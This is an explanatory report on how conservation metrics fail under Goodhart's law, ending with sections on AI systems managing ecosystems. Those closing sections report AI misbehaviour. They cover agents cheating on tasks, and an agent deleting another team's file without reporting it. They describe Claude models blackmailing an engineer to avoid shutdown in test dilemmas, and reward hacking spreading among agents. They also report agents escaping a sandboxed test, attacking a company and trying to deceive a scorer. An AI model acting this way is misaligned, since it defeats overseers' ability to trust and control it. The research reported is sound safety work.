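Planning for several species at once can reduce such conflicts. USGS's *Prioritizing conifer removal for multi-species outcomes* modelled different ways of choosing which sites in eastern Utah to clear of conifers. Choosing sites solely for Brewer's sparrow produced the worst outcome for all five other songbirds considered. Choosing sites to benefit three sagebrush birds equally gave larger expected populations of every species except Brewer's sparrow.

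### Leaving fish for seabirds

Catch limits for small fish such as anchovies and sardines can create a similar conflict. Managers have often aimed for the largest catch a stock can sustain, without setting aside any fish for the seabirds and larger fish that eat them.

Suppose an unfished stock weighs 1 million tonnes. In a standard model, a stock of B tonnes grows each year by

0.4 × B × (1 − B ÷ 1,000,000)

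The fish stock grows fastest, by 100,000 tonnes a year, when it is at 500,000 tonnes, so a manager who cares only about the catch would keep it there. Keeping it at 750,000 tonnes would leave predators 50 percent more fish but reduce the fleet's annual catch by 25 percent, to 75,000 tonnes.

Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Impacts of Fishing Low–Trophic Level Species on Marine Ecosystems*, proposed a similar correction after modelling five marine ecosystems. In their models, halving the fishing rate greatly reduced the effects on other species and still produced about 80 percent of the maximum catch. In *When does fishing forage species affect their predators?*, Hilborn and colleagues (2017) questioned how widely this applies. They found little relationship between the abundance of prey fish and the growth of predator populations in US waters, partly because many predators eat fish too small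 for the fleet to catch. The amount of fish to leave for predators therefore depends on which fish the local predators eat.

### When does an umbrella species work?

Protecting one species, known as an umbrella species, can also protect many others. *Assessing the value of the umbrella-species concept for conservation planning with meta-analysis* (Branton and Richardson, 2011) combined 15 studies and found that places with the umbrella species generally had more species, and more individuals of those species, than places without it. Birds were better umbrella species than mammals. Large animals did no better than small ones, although managers often choose them because they need a lot of space. These comparisons do not prove that protecting the umbrella species helped the others, because all of them may simply prefer good habitat.

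The giant panda shows the strengths and limits of managing for one species. Li and Pimm (2016) found that its range overlaps with those of 70 percent of the forest birds, 70 percent of the forest mammals, and 31 percent of the forest amphibians found only in mainland China. Protection within the panda's range has not been enough for large predators. *Retreat of large carnivores in giant panda distribution range* (2020) reported that leopards had disappeared from 81 percent of the protected areas studied. Leopards need more space than pandas and face other threats, such as poaching.

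An umbrella species is most useful when the other species it is meant to protect need the same habitat and face the same threats. Stopping a developer from ploughing up sagebrush helps both sage-grouse and sagebrush songbirds. But altering the habitat to suit grouse can harm other birds that live there. In Wyoming, managers mowed patches of sagebrush to improve feeding for grouse, and Brewer's sparrows and sage thrashers lost the shrubs they nest in (Carlisle and colleagues, *Nontarget effects on songbirds from habitat manipulation for Greater Sage-Grouse*, 2018).

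### Killing barred owls to save spotted owls

Managers sometimes openly acknowledge that helping one species will harm another. The northern spotted owl lives in old forests in the Pacific Northwest, where logging has destroyed much of its habitat. Barred owls, which are larger and more aggressive, spread there from eastern North America in the twentieth century and now push spotted owls out of the forest that remains.

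In August 2024 the Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a plan that allows trained shooters to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years in Washington, Oregon and California. That is at most about 15,000 a year, which the Service put at less than half a percent of North America's barred owls. Unlike the managers at Kruger, the Service estimated the harm to the other species in advance and set a limit on it.

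The plan also rests on a field experiment. Wiens and colleagues (2021), in *Invader removal triggers competitive release in a threatened avian predator*, compared areas where crews removed barred owls with similar areas where they did not. Spotted owls declined by 0.2 percent a year with removal and 12.1 percent without it. At the faster rate, a population would halve in under six years.

Opponents argue that killing so many owls is cruel and that new ones will keep moving in, so the shooting may never end. The experiment's success did depend on repeated removals, and its results cannot settle the moral objection. Animal-welfare groups sued to stop the plan. In October 2025, the US Senate voted 72 to 25 against a resolution to overturn it.

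The Service's July 2026 work plan also scheduled a proposal to revise the spotted owl's critical habitat, the area designated as essential to its survival. The proposal was due in the fiscal year ending that September. Culling can help spotted owls only where enough old forest remains for them, so a revision that led to more logging could undo some of culling's benefit.

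## Which kinds of metric failure recur, and what remedies fit them?

Hectares planted, forest credits and rat tails all proved poor proxies, but for different reasons, so a remedy that suits one case may do nothing for another. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways pursuing a proxy can break its link with the goal, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They note that these often occur together.

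### Four ways a proxy can fail

Regressional failure comes from picking the highest scores on an imperfect measure. A high score usually reflects some merit and some luck, so a funder who picks the top scorers also picks the luckiest errors. The simplest model is

proxy = goal + error

Suppose the quality of a country's nature reserves averages 50 and follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Survey errors average zero, follow a normal distribution too, vary just as much as quality does, and have nothing to do with it. The best estimate of a reserve's true quality is then

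average + (score − average) × variance of goal ÷ (variance of goal + variance of error)

When true quality and measurement error have equal variances, on average half of an extreme score's distance from the average is error. A reserve that scores 80, 30 points above the average, probably has a true quality of about 65.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that no inexact measure can avoid this. But according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), it is the easiest failure to correct, because the funder can discount high scores in this way. The discount can change which reserve ranks first. If a second reserve scores only 72, but in a longer survey with a quarter of the error variance, its expected quality is 50 + 22 × 0.8 = 67.6, which makes it the better choice despite its lower score.

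Extremal failure occurs when someone pushes the proxy beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. Surveys of farmland with up to 20 percent tree cover might find more bird species wherever there are more trees. A planner who then raised tree cover to 90 percent would create a closed forest, and open-country birds would leave. The relationship between tree cover and species may have been curved all along, with too little data to show it, or it may change abruptly at some threshold. In either case, the planner would see little sign of the problem in the existing data.

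Causal failure occurs when acting on the proxy does not advance the goal. Otters may be a good sign of a clean river, but releasing captive otters does not clean the water. This kind of failure can happen even when the person acting has not misunderstood anything. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a model of wind speeds is accurate until someone uses it to build windmills, which slow the wind.

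Adversarial failure requires other people who exploit the measure for their own aims. Some change the world to raise the number, as Hanoi's rat farmers did. Others only choose what to submit, which need not be dishonest but makes a regressional or extremal failure worse.

### Sorting the conservation cases

Manheim and Garrabrant did not apply their types to conservation, and some of these cases could reasonably go elsewhere.

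| Case | Goal | Proxy | Type | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's forest credits | Extra carbon | Carbon above a regional average | Regressional and adversarial | Strong for excess credits, but few years of data on logging |
| Credited forests in dry regions | Carbon stored for a century | Carbon standing today | Possibly extremal | Strong for fire losses, weak that credits discouraged thinning |
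| Chile's planting subsidy | Trees on unforested land | Hectares planted | Adversarial, with a rule not enforced | Moderate, from a simulation that found a small effect |
| US wetland trading | Wetland functions | Acres | Adversarial, and a poor measure | Good for lost flood protection |
| Share of land protected | Less habitat loss | Area | Adversarial, and a poor measure | Strong for bias toward unthreatened land, weak that targets caused it |
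| Registering land already conserved | Less habitat loss | Area | Causal | Plausible, but little area so far |
| Woodpecker rules | Habitat | Presence of the birds | Adversarial | Good for some early cutting, but net effect unknown |
| Hanoi's rat bounty | Fewer rats | Tails | Adversarial | Good that people cheated, but scale unknown |
| Fort Benning's pig bounty | Fewer pigs | Tails | Causal | Good that pigs did not decline, but no comparison base |
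| Red List Index | Fewer extinctions | Index value | Adversarial, if it happens | A warning only |
| Australian averted-loss offsets | No net loss | Credits against assumed decline | Not Goodhart: wrong baseline | Strong for steep baselines, but few studies of outcomes |
| Maps of missing trees | Restored forest | Shortfall from predicted tree cover | Not Goodhart: wrong measure | Strong for the fault, disputed for the planting that followed |
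| National forest totals | Natural forest | All forest | Not Goodhart: wrong measure | Strong that totals can hide losses |
| Habitat promised on English building sites | Better habitat | Biodiversity units | Not Goodhart: weak enforcement | Good for weak checks, but outcomes not yet known |

California's credits fit two types because the regional average is an imprecise benchmark, and the owners who join are mostly those it favours.

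Adversarial failures are the most common in the table, though that may partly reflect what researchers look for. No case is a clear example of extremal failure. The closest is the dry forest where each added tonne of carbon is also fuel for fire, but the evidence does not show a point beyond which storing more carbon today means storing less in the long run.

The four cases that are not Goodhart failures call for more ordinary repairs. A forest agency can report natural forest separately, and a council can hire someone to visit the meadow. Clever incentives would add little. In Chile, too, enforcing the existing ban on converting native forest would have turned a subsidy with no detectable carbon benefit into one with a clear gain. The table omits Kruger's water points and the removal of cats from Macquarie Island because nobody there was pursuing a numerical target. The problems in those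 cases were side effects of the actions themselves.

### When is a proxy harmful and not just useless?

Pushing a proxy too far may only waste effort, or it may undo earlier progress. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same model, in which the proxy is the goal plus an error. They show that which outcome occurs depends largely on how often very large errors occur, though they assume for most of their results that the error is independent of the goal.

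If the goal and the error both follow normal distributions, choosing ever higher scores keeps improving the goal, although the scores become less and less useful for identifying the best of the top candidates. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but not negligible, the outcome can be very different.

Suppose a funder measures 1,000 projects whose true benefits are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The measurements are perfect except in 10 randomly chosen projects, where a mistake adds 20. Measured and true benefit still correlate strongly, at about 0.8. If the funder chooses the 110 projects with the highest measurements, their true benefit averages about 9.1. But the top 10 were all mismeasured, and their true benefit averages only about 5, the same as if the funder had chosen projects at random.

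El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar result for goals with an upper limit and errors that follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. Greater selectivity at first raises the goal and then lowers it again, back to the average without any selection. As a rough guide, they suggest that it can be counterproductive to choose a smaller share of candidates than

√(1 ÷ correlation² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.9, that is nearly half of all candidates, and with 0.99 it is 14 percent. But if the true benefits also have a heavy tail, the harm may start only with far stricter selection, or never. This matters in conservation because a few sites can hold a large share of the rare species.

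*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that error is independent of the goal and distinguishes four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens to the goal as the proxy rises | Conditions that can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed error |
| Benign | Reaches its maximum, but the proxy stops being informative | Both normal, with the goal varying more than the error |
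| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Light-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Light-tailed goal, with the largest errors where the goal is lowest |

The two papers use "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it when higher scores go with worse outcomes among the top candidates, even if the goal never falls below its average without selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi use it only when the goal falls to its minimum.

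They prove the strong outcome for one model, in which the expected goal shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ m^(b−1), where m is the score a candidate must beat and a larger b means a thinner tail. Doubling the required score cuts the expected goal to a quarter when b is 3, and to an eighth when b is 4. So a thinner tail makes the expected goal shrink faster in this model, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. How error and goal are linked can therefore matter as much as how large the errors get.

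Carbon credits may have an unhelpful link of this kind between error and real benefit, because the error can be largest for dense forests that nobody planned to log, where the real benefit is zero. But neither paper tests its theorems on conservation data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate theirs with a simulated recommendation system, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy-tailed errors are in practice. The recalculated credits of 65 Californian projects are closer than most data to what such a test would need, but 65 projects are too few to show the shape of the error distribution's tail, and the recalculation corrected only one source of error.

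### Baselines from matched sites

A regulator can reduce the errors that owners exploit by replacing the forecast baseline with an observed one. At the start, the regulator chooses similar sites outside the scheme. It then measures both groups of sites every few years and gives credit only for the difference between them. This is called a dynamic baseline because it changes with conditions on the comparison sites.

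Suppose an enrolled forest grows from 100 to 108 tonnes of carbon per acre in ten years, while matched forests grow from 100 to 106. Under a dynamic baseline, the owner earns credit for 2 tonnes per acre. A fixed baseline of 80 tonnes would have given credit for 28, including 20 on the first day. The dynamic baseline also gives no credit for regrowth that would have happened anyway in California's coastal forests.

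The evidence for dynamic baselines is indirect. When researchers compared California's projects with matched land, they found little sign of reduced logging, so a dynamic baseline would probably have produced far fewer credits. That doesn't show that such a scheme would store more carbon. Owners would have to wait years for an uncertain income, and some who would otherwise have changed their logging might not. The regulator would also have to keep measuring land whose owners it does not pay.

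Owners can also game the comparison. If a sawmill replaces timber from the enrolled forest with timber from the matched land, the matched forests might reach only 103 tonnes. The credit would then rise from 2 tonnes to 5, even though logging had only moved from one forest to the other. A company with land in both groups could do this deliberately, so the regulator should choose the comparison sites itself and preferably keep them secret. Even then, the regulator can match sites by slope, species and distance to a mill, but not by their owners' private plans.

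### Paying for wolverine births

Another approach is to pay for something very close to the goal. In northern Sweden, wolverines feed largely on semi-domestic reindeer herded by Indigenous Sámi communities. Zabel and Holm-Muller (2008) estimated that each wolverine or lynx kills roughly 40 reindeer a year. Illegal killing was the main cause of death among adult wolverines.

In 1996 the state stopped compensating herders for dead reindeer and began paying their communities for each documented wolverine reproduction, meaning a female with cubs. Since 2002 the payment has been about SEK 200,000 (roughly €21,000 at 2015 exchange rates). The scheme makes a rare animal a source of income, unlike the woodpecker rules, which made it a cost to the landowner. The payment does not depend on losses, so herders do not reduce it by guarding their reindeer well.

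Registered wolverine reproductions rose from 57 in 2002 to 125 in 2012. *Paying for an Endangered Predator Leads to Population Recovery* (Persson, Rauset and Chapron 2015) tested whether the payments were responsible by examining how 95 radio-tracked adults died. Each year, poachers killed an estimated 21 percent of adult males but only 8 percent of adult females, whose reproductions earn the payments. In Norway, where hunting is legal, females made up half of the wolverines killed, which suggests that the difference is not simply due to females being harder to kill. In a population model, the actual death rates produced growth of 6 percent a year, while poaching females at the same rate as males produced a decline of 3 percent a year.

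Finland has similar reindeer herding but pays for dead reindeer, and it has recorded extremely few wolverine births in its herding area. This supports the Swedish scheme, but the two countries may differ in other ways. Persson and colleagues also had no good data from before 1996, and they could not separate the effects of the money and the monitoring, which puts officials near the dens just when poaching is easiest. Registered births grew by about 8 percent a year, faster than the model predicts, so some of the increase may come from herders and officials finding a larger share of the dens.

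*The Paradox of Success in Conservation Performance Payments* (Pettersson, Persson and Aronsson, 2026) combined nearly 30 years of records with interviews and found that the wolverine recovery has since reversed in Norrbotten, Sweden's northernmost county. The national population is still doing well. Success makes the scheme more expensive, since more wolverines mean more dead reindeer and more births to pay for, but Sweden hardly raised the payment and its real value roughly halved. Mild winters with poor snow also made dens harder to find, so herders bore losses from wolverines that nobody counted. Missed dens probably explain some of the recorded decline, though the researchers believe part of it is real.

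Herders and the state both have reasons to distort such a measure. Herders gain from every registered den, which is one reason to have officials certify them, while the state saves money on every den it misses. Many herders told the researchers that the state did all it could to avoid paying. Sweden is now moving to DNA surveys that count individual wolverines. These depend less on snow, but SLU's *Crisis for Sweden’s celebrated model for coexistence between carnivores and reindeer herders* (2026) warns that they may weaken the protection of females. If a male brings the same payment as a breeding female, the scheme no longer favours the animals that matter most for population growth.

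The money also goes to a community, so a herder who kills a wolverine bears only part of the lost income. Zabel found that larger Sámi village size directly worsened conservation outcomes but indirectly improved them through the way villages share the money.

### A lottery for forest payments in Uganda

Assigning an incentive at random is the most reliable way to find out whether it advances the goal. *Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017) did this in 121 villages in western Uganda. Public lotteries selected 60 of them for a two-year programme that paid forest owners $28 per hectare a year not to clear trees. Owners had to enrol all their primary forest, and a local conservation group made spot checks.

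Tree cover fell by 4.2 percent in the villages with payments and by 9.1 percent in the others. The researchers measured this from satellite images, not from the spot checks that determined who got paid, so any clearing that owners hid from inspectors would still have been counted. They also measured whole villages, which would have revealed owners protecting enrolled forest while cutting trees nearby. They found no sign that clearing had moved to nearby land but could not rule out effects further away.

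Only 32 percent of eligible owners enrolled, mostly because the rest had not heard of the programme, did not understand it or found it hard to join. The low enrolment may have helped the result. Jayachandran and colleagues calculated that the programme would have saved nothing if the same number of owners had enrolled but they had been the ones least likely to clear their forest. A larger scheme with better publicity could attract more of those owners, as California's did, so a national programme may not match a good trial result.

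The payments and administration cost about $0.46 per tonne of carbon dioxide delayed, and the researchers valued the benefit at $1.11. The ratio of benefit to cost depends on what owners do after the payments end. The benefit would be 0.8 times the cost if they cleared all the spared forest at once, and 14.8 times the cost if they went back to their normal rate of clearing.

*Evaluating the permanence of forest conservation following the end of payments* (2018) used satellite images from nearly four years later and found that deforestation had resumed. *Payment for environmental services to reduce deforestation*, a study of 268 owners, also found that former recipients no longer conserved more forest than others, but the forest saved earlier was still there. That favours the more optimistic estimate, though this comparison did not use a lottery. Vorlaufer et al. (2023), in *Payments for ecosystem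 services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior*, found no lasting loss of people's own motivation to conserve, which some had feared payments would cause.

A trial like this requires satellite images, surveys and a control group that receives no payments during the trial. It also needs many similar units, so it could not have settled the argument over the cats on Macquarie Island. Some people can lose even when the average result is favourable. Owners in the programme let fewer people gather firewood on their land, which probably hurt poorer neighbours with no forest of their own.

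### Making a metric harder to game

In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) collects strategies for designing measures that people will try to exploit. His examples come mostly from education, business and research. The strategies are sensible suggestions for conservation, but he does not test them there.

Using several metrics helps when a single one leaves out part of the goal. A payment based only on carbon gives wildlife no weight, so even a crude bird survey could be an improvement. But the metrics must not all have the same weakness. Trees planted, canopy cover and hectares under forest would all rise if an owner replaced native scrub with eucalyptus. Each added metric also costs money and gives the regulator another measure to defend. Combining metrics into one score makes comparison easier, but lets an owner offset lost birds with cheap carbon.

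Manheim also suggests leaving part of the reward to chance, so that people cannot tell exactly what will be rewarded. Random audits apply the same idea to inspection. Suppose a developer saves £20,000 by not creating a promised meadow. If the council inspects one site in ten, the fine has to exceed £200,000 to remove the expected profit. If it inspects half the sites, the fine has to exceed only £40,000. The council can therefore keep inspection costs low only if the law allows large fines and the council can collect them. A developer could avoid paying by putting each site in a separate company and closing that company before the inspection.

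A regulator can also choose the measure after the work is finished. It might publish ten possible measures of a restored wetland and select three five years later. Landowners who do not know which three will count have more reason to restore the whole wetland. They may also see the choice as unfair, and officials could pick the measures that suit their friends. Manheim recommends leaving the decision to an uninvolved third party, or fixing a random procedure in advance. Keeping the measures entirely secret has a similar effect, but people tend to work them out once they see who gets paid.

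The natural remedy for extremal failures is to stop maximizing the metric. A scheme could pay for added carbon in a dry forest only up to the density that the forest can hold without a severe fire risk. This gives up some carbon if the limit is too low, and landowners may lobby to raise it. A limit can also become a target. In an earlier version of *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), Manheim cites a cap on airline crews' working hours, which airlines then tried to get as close to as possible.

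Before adopting any of these, a regulator can ask experts how they would cheat. A forester could have pointed out that tanoak stands would benefit from a regional average. The exercise takes little more than a few days of the experts' time, but it is less useful if they will later profit from loopholes they choose not to mention.

No one will foresee everything, so Manheim recommends scheduled reviews as well. Reviews suit ecosystems because a baseline or fire rating can go out of date within a decade. But a landowner who plants trees for a 50-year return needs some assurance that the rules will last, and every review gives the industry another chance to weaken the rules. One compromise is to apply new rules only to new projects, though owners who hear of a stricter rule in advance may rush to enrol under the old one.

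## What would an AI that manages ecosystems inherit?

Conservation planners already use software to choose sites for reserves. Marxan, the most widely used program, looks for the cheapest set of sites that meets fixed targets, such as covering 10 percent of every species' range. It normally makes one plan from one set of data. *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called CAPTAIN that learns to choose sites one after another as conditions change. CAPTAIN maximizes a number that people choose, so researchers can use it to see what happens when that number is a bad choice.

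### How CAPTAIN chooses reserves

CAPTAIN uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions, receives a numerical reward for each and adjusts itself to increase its reward. It learns in a simulated landscape where many species reproduce, spread and die while human disturbance grows and the climate warms.

1. **State.** The simulation tracks the species in each cell of the landscape, along with disturbance, climate, the cost of protection and the remaining budget. CAPTAIN works from a summary of this, such as how many species in each block of cells have no protection elsewhere.
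2. **Action.** A small neural network gives each block a probability, and the system protects one block per step if the budget allows. Disturbance there immediately drops to a low level.
3. **Reward.** In the standard version, the score depends on how many species survive.
4. **Learning.** The program makes random changes to the network, runs a full simulation with each, and shifts the network toward the changes that scored best.

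Silvestro and colleagues trained versions with three different rewards and compared each with protecting blocks at random, averaging over 250 simulations.

| What the reward counted | Result compared with random protection |
|---|---|
| Surviving species | 26% more species protected |
| Economic value of surviving species | 10.9% fewer species lost |
| Area protected | 27.6% more cells protected, but 13.6% more species lost |

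Results under the last two policies varied so much that their species losses did not differ significantly from those under random protection. The safest reading is that maximizing area did no better for species than choosing blocks at random.

When the system was rewarded for the area it protected, it bought the cheapest cells. CAPTAIN sets the cost of protection in proportion to human disturbance, so these were also the least disturbed cells. Governments have often chosen real reserves in the same way, but the simulation included no political incentives, so the reward alone produced the bias.

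Silvestro and colleagues also applied a version trained only in simulation to maps of 1,517 tree species in Madagascar. With a budget for at most 10 percent of the land, it covered at least 10 percent of every species' range in 68 percent of runs, while Marxan did so in no more than 2 percent. The test compared plans on a map, and nobody has tracked whether the trees survive.

### Newer systems still only give advice

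In *Beyond Expected Value* (2026), Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues tested a newer version of CAPTAIN on 583 marine species in New Zealand. By the end of the simulation, 60 species were critically endangered without protection, compared with 5 or 6 under the system's plans. These figures are the model's own forecasts, and its time steps do not correspond to calendar years. The researchers intend the system to inform human decision-makers, who would still have to deal with the law, politics and the people who use the sea.

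Other recent systems have a similar role. *Using artificial intelligence to optimize ecological restoration for climate and biodiversity* extends CAPTAIN to choosing land to restore. *Maximizing Nature-based Solutions using Artificial Intelligence* presents an AI agent that selects places in Canada to conserve or restore. The agent considers threatened species, ecological integrity, carbon and surface water, according to Sustainability in the Digital Age. *Spread of Chronic Wasting Disease under Stochastic Environmental Conditions* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to control a fatal disease of deer, but only in a mathematical model.

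Running an ecosystem would also mean ordering planting, opening and closing water points, deciding on culls, checking the results and adjusting the plan over decades. None of these systems does that. A general-purpose AI agent, which can read reports, write instructions and operate other software, could do more of this work, so it matters how such agents treat the objectives they are given.

### One hundred hectares

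Suppose a government gives an AI system 100 hectares of bare land and tells it to store as much carbon as possible. A hectare of plantation provides 8 units of carbon and 0.2 of biodiversity, while a hectare of native forest provides 3 and 1. (The figures are invented. Over a century native forest would often store more, but a system judged after 10 or 20 years might well face numbers like these.) With p hectares of plantation and native forest on the rest,

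carbon = 8p + 3(100 − p) = 300 + 5p

biodiversity = 0.2p + (100 − p) = 100 − 0.8p

Carbon is highest when p, the percentage of land planted with eucalyptus, is 100, so the system plants eucalyptus everywhere. The government then adds a rule that the biodiversity score must be at least 60. Now p cannot exceed 50, and the plan with the most carbon is half plantation and half native forest.

The rule helps as long as the biodiversity score is accurate. But suppose the score comes from counting birds at fixed survey points, and the system finds a third option, plantation with nest boxes and fruiting shrubs around those points. Each hectare stores 7.5 units of carbon and scores 0.6 for biodiversity, but its real biodiversity value is still 0.2.

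| Plan with the most carbon | Carbon | Biodiversity score | Real biodiversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule: all plantation | 800 | 20 | 20 |
| Score of at least 60: half plantation, half native forest | 550 | 60 | 60 |
| Same rule, with the third option: all decorated plantation | 750 | 60 | 20 |

The constraint has become the next proxy. It now costs 50 units of carbon and yields no extra wildlife.

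Even without the decorated plantation, the best plan exactly meets the biodiversity minimum, so an overestimate causes a shortfall. If native forest were worth 0.9 rather than 1, the half-and-half plan would deliver 55 units of biodiversity instead of 60.

### When does leaving something out do harm?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of the first result. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. If the machine keeps improving its score until the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the machine could lower it, use the freed resources to raise one in its objective, and score higher.

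The 100 hectares fit this theorem. Every mix of the two original land uses satisfies

carbon + 6.25 × biodiversity = 925

Each unit of biodiversity given up therefore gains 6.25 units of carbon. The system keeps making this trade until biodiversity falls to 20, the lowest value these land uses allow.

Replacing 100 hectares of native forest with plantation gains 500 units of carbon and loses 80 units of biodiversity. This alone does not prove harm, because the trade is an improvement for anyone who values a unit of biodiversity at less than 6.25 units of carbon.

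Under two further conditions, a second theorem shows that optimizing any incomplete objective eventually leaves the person arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The 100 hectares don't meet the second condition because biodiversity can't drop below 20. A system managing a whole river basin might come closer to meeting it if its objective left out drinking water.

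Both theorems assume that the attributes always compete for limited resources. In ecosystems they often rise together at first, as when native trees on eroded pasture store carbon, support wildlife and hold the soil. The attributes start to compete once such joint gains run out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an example from online recommendations in which the total value to the designer rises for a while before it falls. A few good years would therefore not prove that an objective is safe.

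*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that whether an incomplete objective is dangerous depends on the task and on what the system can do. If a system may only choose which native species to plant on old pasture, it can't clear a forest, however narrow its objective.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares badly specified AI objectives with contracts between people, which also cannot cover every situation. A forestry contractor paid by the tonne of carbon will usually know not to drain the village well, even if the contract doesn't mention it. An AI system would need a way to take into account what a community considers wrong.

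We can learn little about extremely powerful systems from small models. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, argue that a model useful for studying such systems would have to let the system dismantle almost anything around it. The model would also have to include at least one realistic way for the system to get around its restrictions, such as acting through other agents. The 100-hectare model falls far short of this, so it illustrates a trade-off but doesn't predict what a very capable system would do.

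### Do current AI systems exploit their objectives?

A specification problem is a mismatch between the objective given to an AI system and what its designers want. Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose, as the decorated plantation does.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 AI models cheated on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rate ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

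In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Clearing an "unused" hectare that turns out to be a breeding site would be a similar mistake, but harder to undo.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all of them cheated at least sometimes, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When testers asked the models about the cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its figures as lower bounds, because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some.

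Training can reduce an AI's misbehaviour, but it can also make the test for misbehaviour unreliable. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes older Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on similar dilemmas lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test, but separate automated audits showed no such improvement. Campbell described a similar effect from teaching to the test in Texarkana. Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well on the test with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and also improved results on a broader assessment.

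None of these tests involved an ecosystem, so nobody can turn a score of 0.8 percent into a rate of bad decisions about land. Gray Swan's scenarios are computer tasks whose results testers can check soon afterwards. A forest manager's errors may take decades to appear, so a system would have more room to exploit its objective before its overseers noticed. The tests show that capable AI systems sometimes exploit an objective without being told to, and that the rate varies greatly between models. A government choosing a system could use these tests to rule out the worst candidates, but it would still need trials on land.

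A landscape might also have many AI managers, perhaps one for each district. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Having an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat gave little protection, since 34 percent of agents still cheated afterwards. If one district's system found the nest-box trick, sharing its records could spread the trick to the others.

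### Which of the four failures would remain?

Replacing human managers with an AI system would not eliminate any of the four types of failure, but it would change how serious each one is.

Regressional failure, which comes from picking the highest scores on an imperfect measure, is the easiest to reduce. An AI system could combine satellite images, sound recordings and field surveys, estimate the error in each and discount high scores accordingly. Frequent data help even when they are imperfect. CAPTAIN protected 24.9 percent more species than random protection when it used error-prone surveys at every step, like those volunteers might produce, and 20 percent more when it used one perfect survey at the start.

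But a system that searches more plans also finds larger errors. Suppose the true quality of possible plans follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the errors in their scores are independent of quality and follow the same kind of curve, also with a standard deviation of 10. On average, the best-scoring plan out of 1,000 will score about 46 points above the mean but be only about 23 points better than the average plan. The best-scoring plan out of a million will score about 69 points above the mean and be about 34 points better. The longer search finds a better plan, but the score overstates that plan's quality by more. If huge errors are more common than a bell curve predicts, the longer search could even find a worse plan.

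Extremal failure could get worse, because a fast optimizer is more likely to push an ecosystem into conditions that its data never covered.

The evidence is mixed on whether an AI manager would avoid causal failure. A system that tracked hundreds of variables might have detected zebra and lions gathering around Kruger's water points while the roan were still numerous, if someone had connected those counts to its objective. It could also test an action on randomly chosen plots before using it everywhere. But a system trained in a simulation also learns the simulation's mistakes. CAPTAIN assumes that protection works immediately, which is not true of most reserves in the Chaco. A plan based on that assumption could direct heavy spending to places where nobody will enforce the rules.

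An AI manager seems to have its clearest advantage in avoiding adversarial failure. It owns no timber and no shares in a pulp company. It could also compare thousands of enrolled forests with matched land every year, so owners could no longer profit from an outdated baseline. But owners could still study a predictable program to find out what it pays for, and the company that sells the program would also want its results to look good.

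The system could also exploit the measure itself. A reward can lead to this without any financial motive, and a system that controls its own sensors has more ways to do it. In CAPTAIN's 2022 experiments, the researchers fixed the survey schedule in advance and calculated the reward from the simulation's complete record of surviving species. Neither protection carries over automatically to a real forest, where no such record exists and a manager may decide where to put the recorders. Faisal reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test, attacked the AI company Hugging Face and looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

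### Uncertainty about the objective

One proposed safeguard is to make the system treat its objective as uncertain. In the 100-hectare example, suppose experts think a hectare of native forest is worth between 0.8 and 1 unit of biodiversity. A cautious system would plan for 0.8, so it would grow about 67 hectares of native forest instead of 50, and carbon would fall from 550 to 467.

This protects only against the doubts that someone has included. Caution about the value of native forest, for example, would not have exposed the problem with the nest boxes. Quintero Ossa and colleagues tried a related method, training CAPTAIN on the worst quarter of its simulated futures. Compared with ordinary training, this left fewer species near threatened (20 instead of 28) but two endangered instead of none. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference may be due to chance. The team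 explains that the simulated futures were too similar to include a real worst case.

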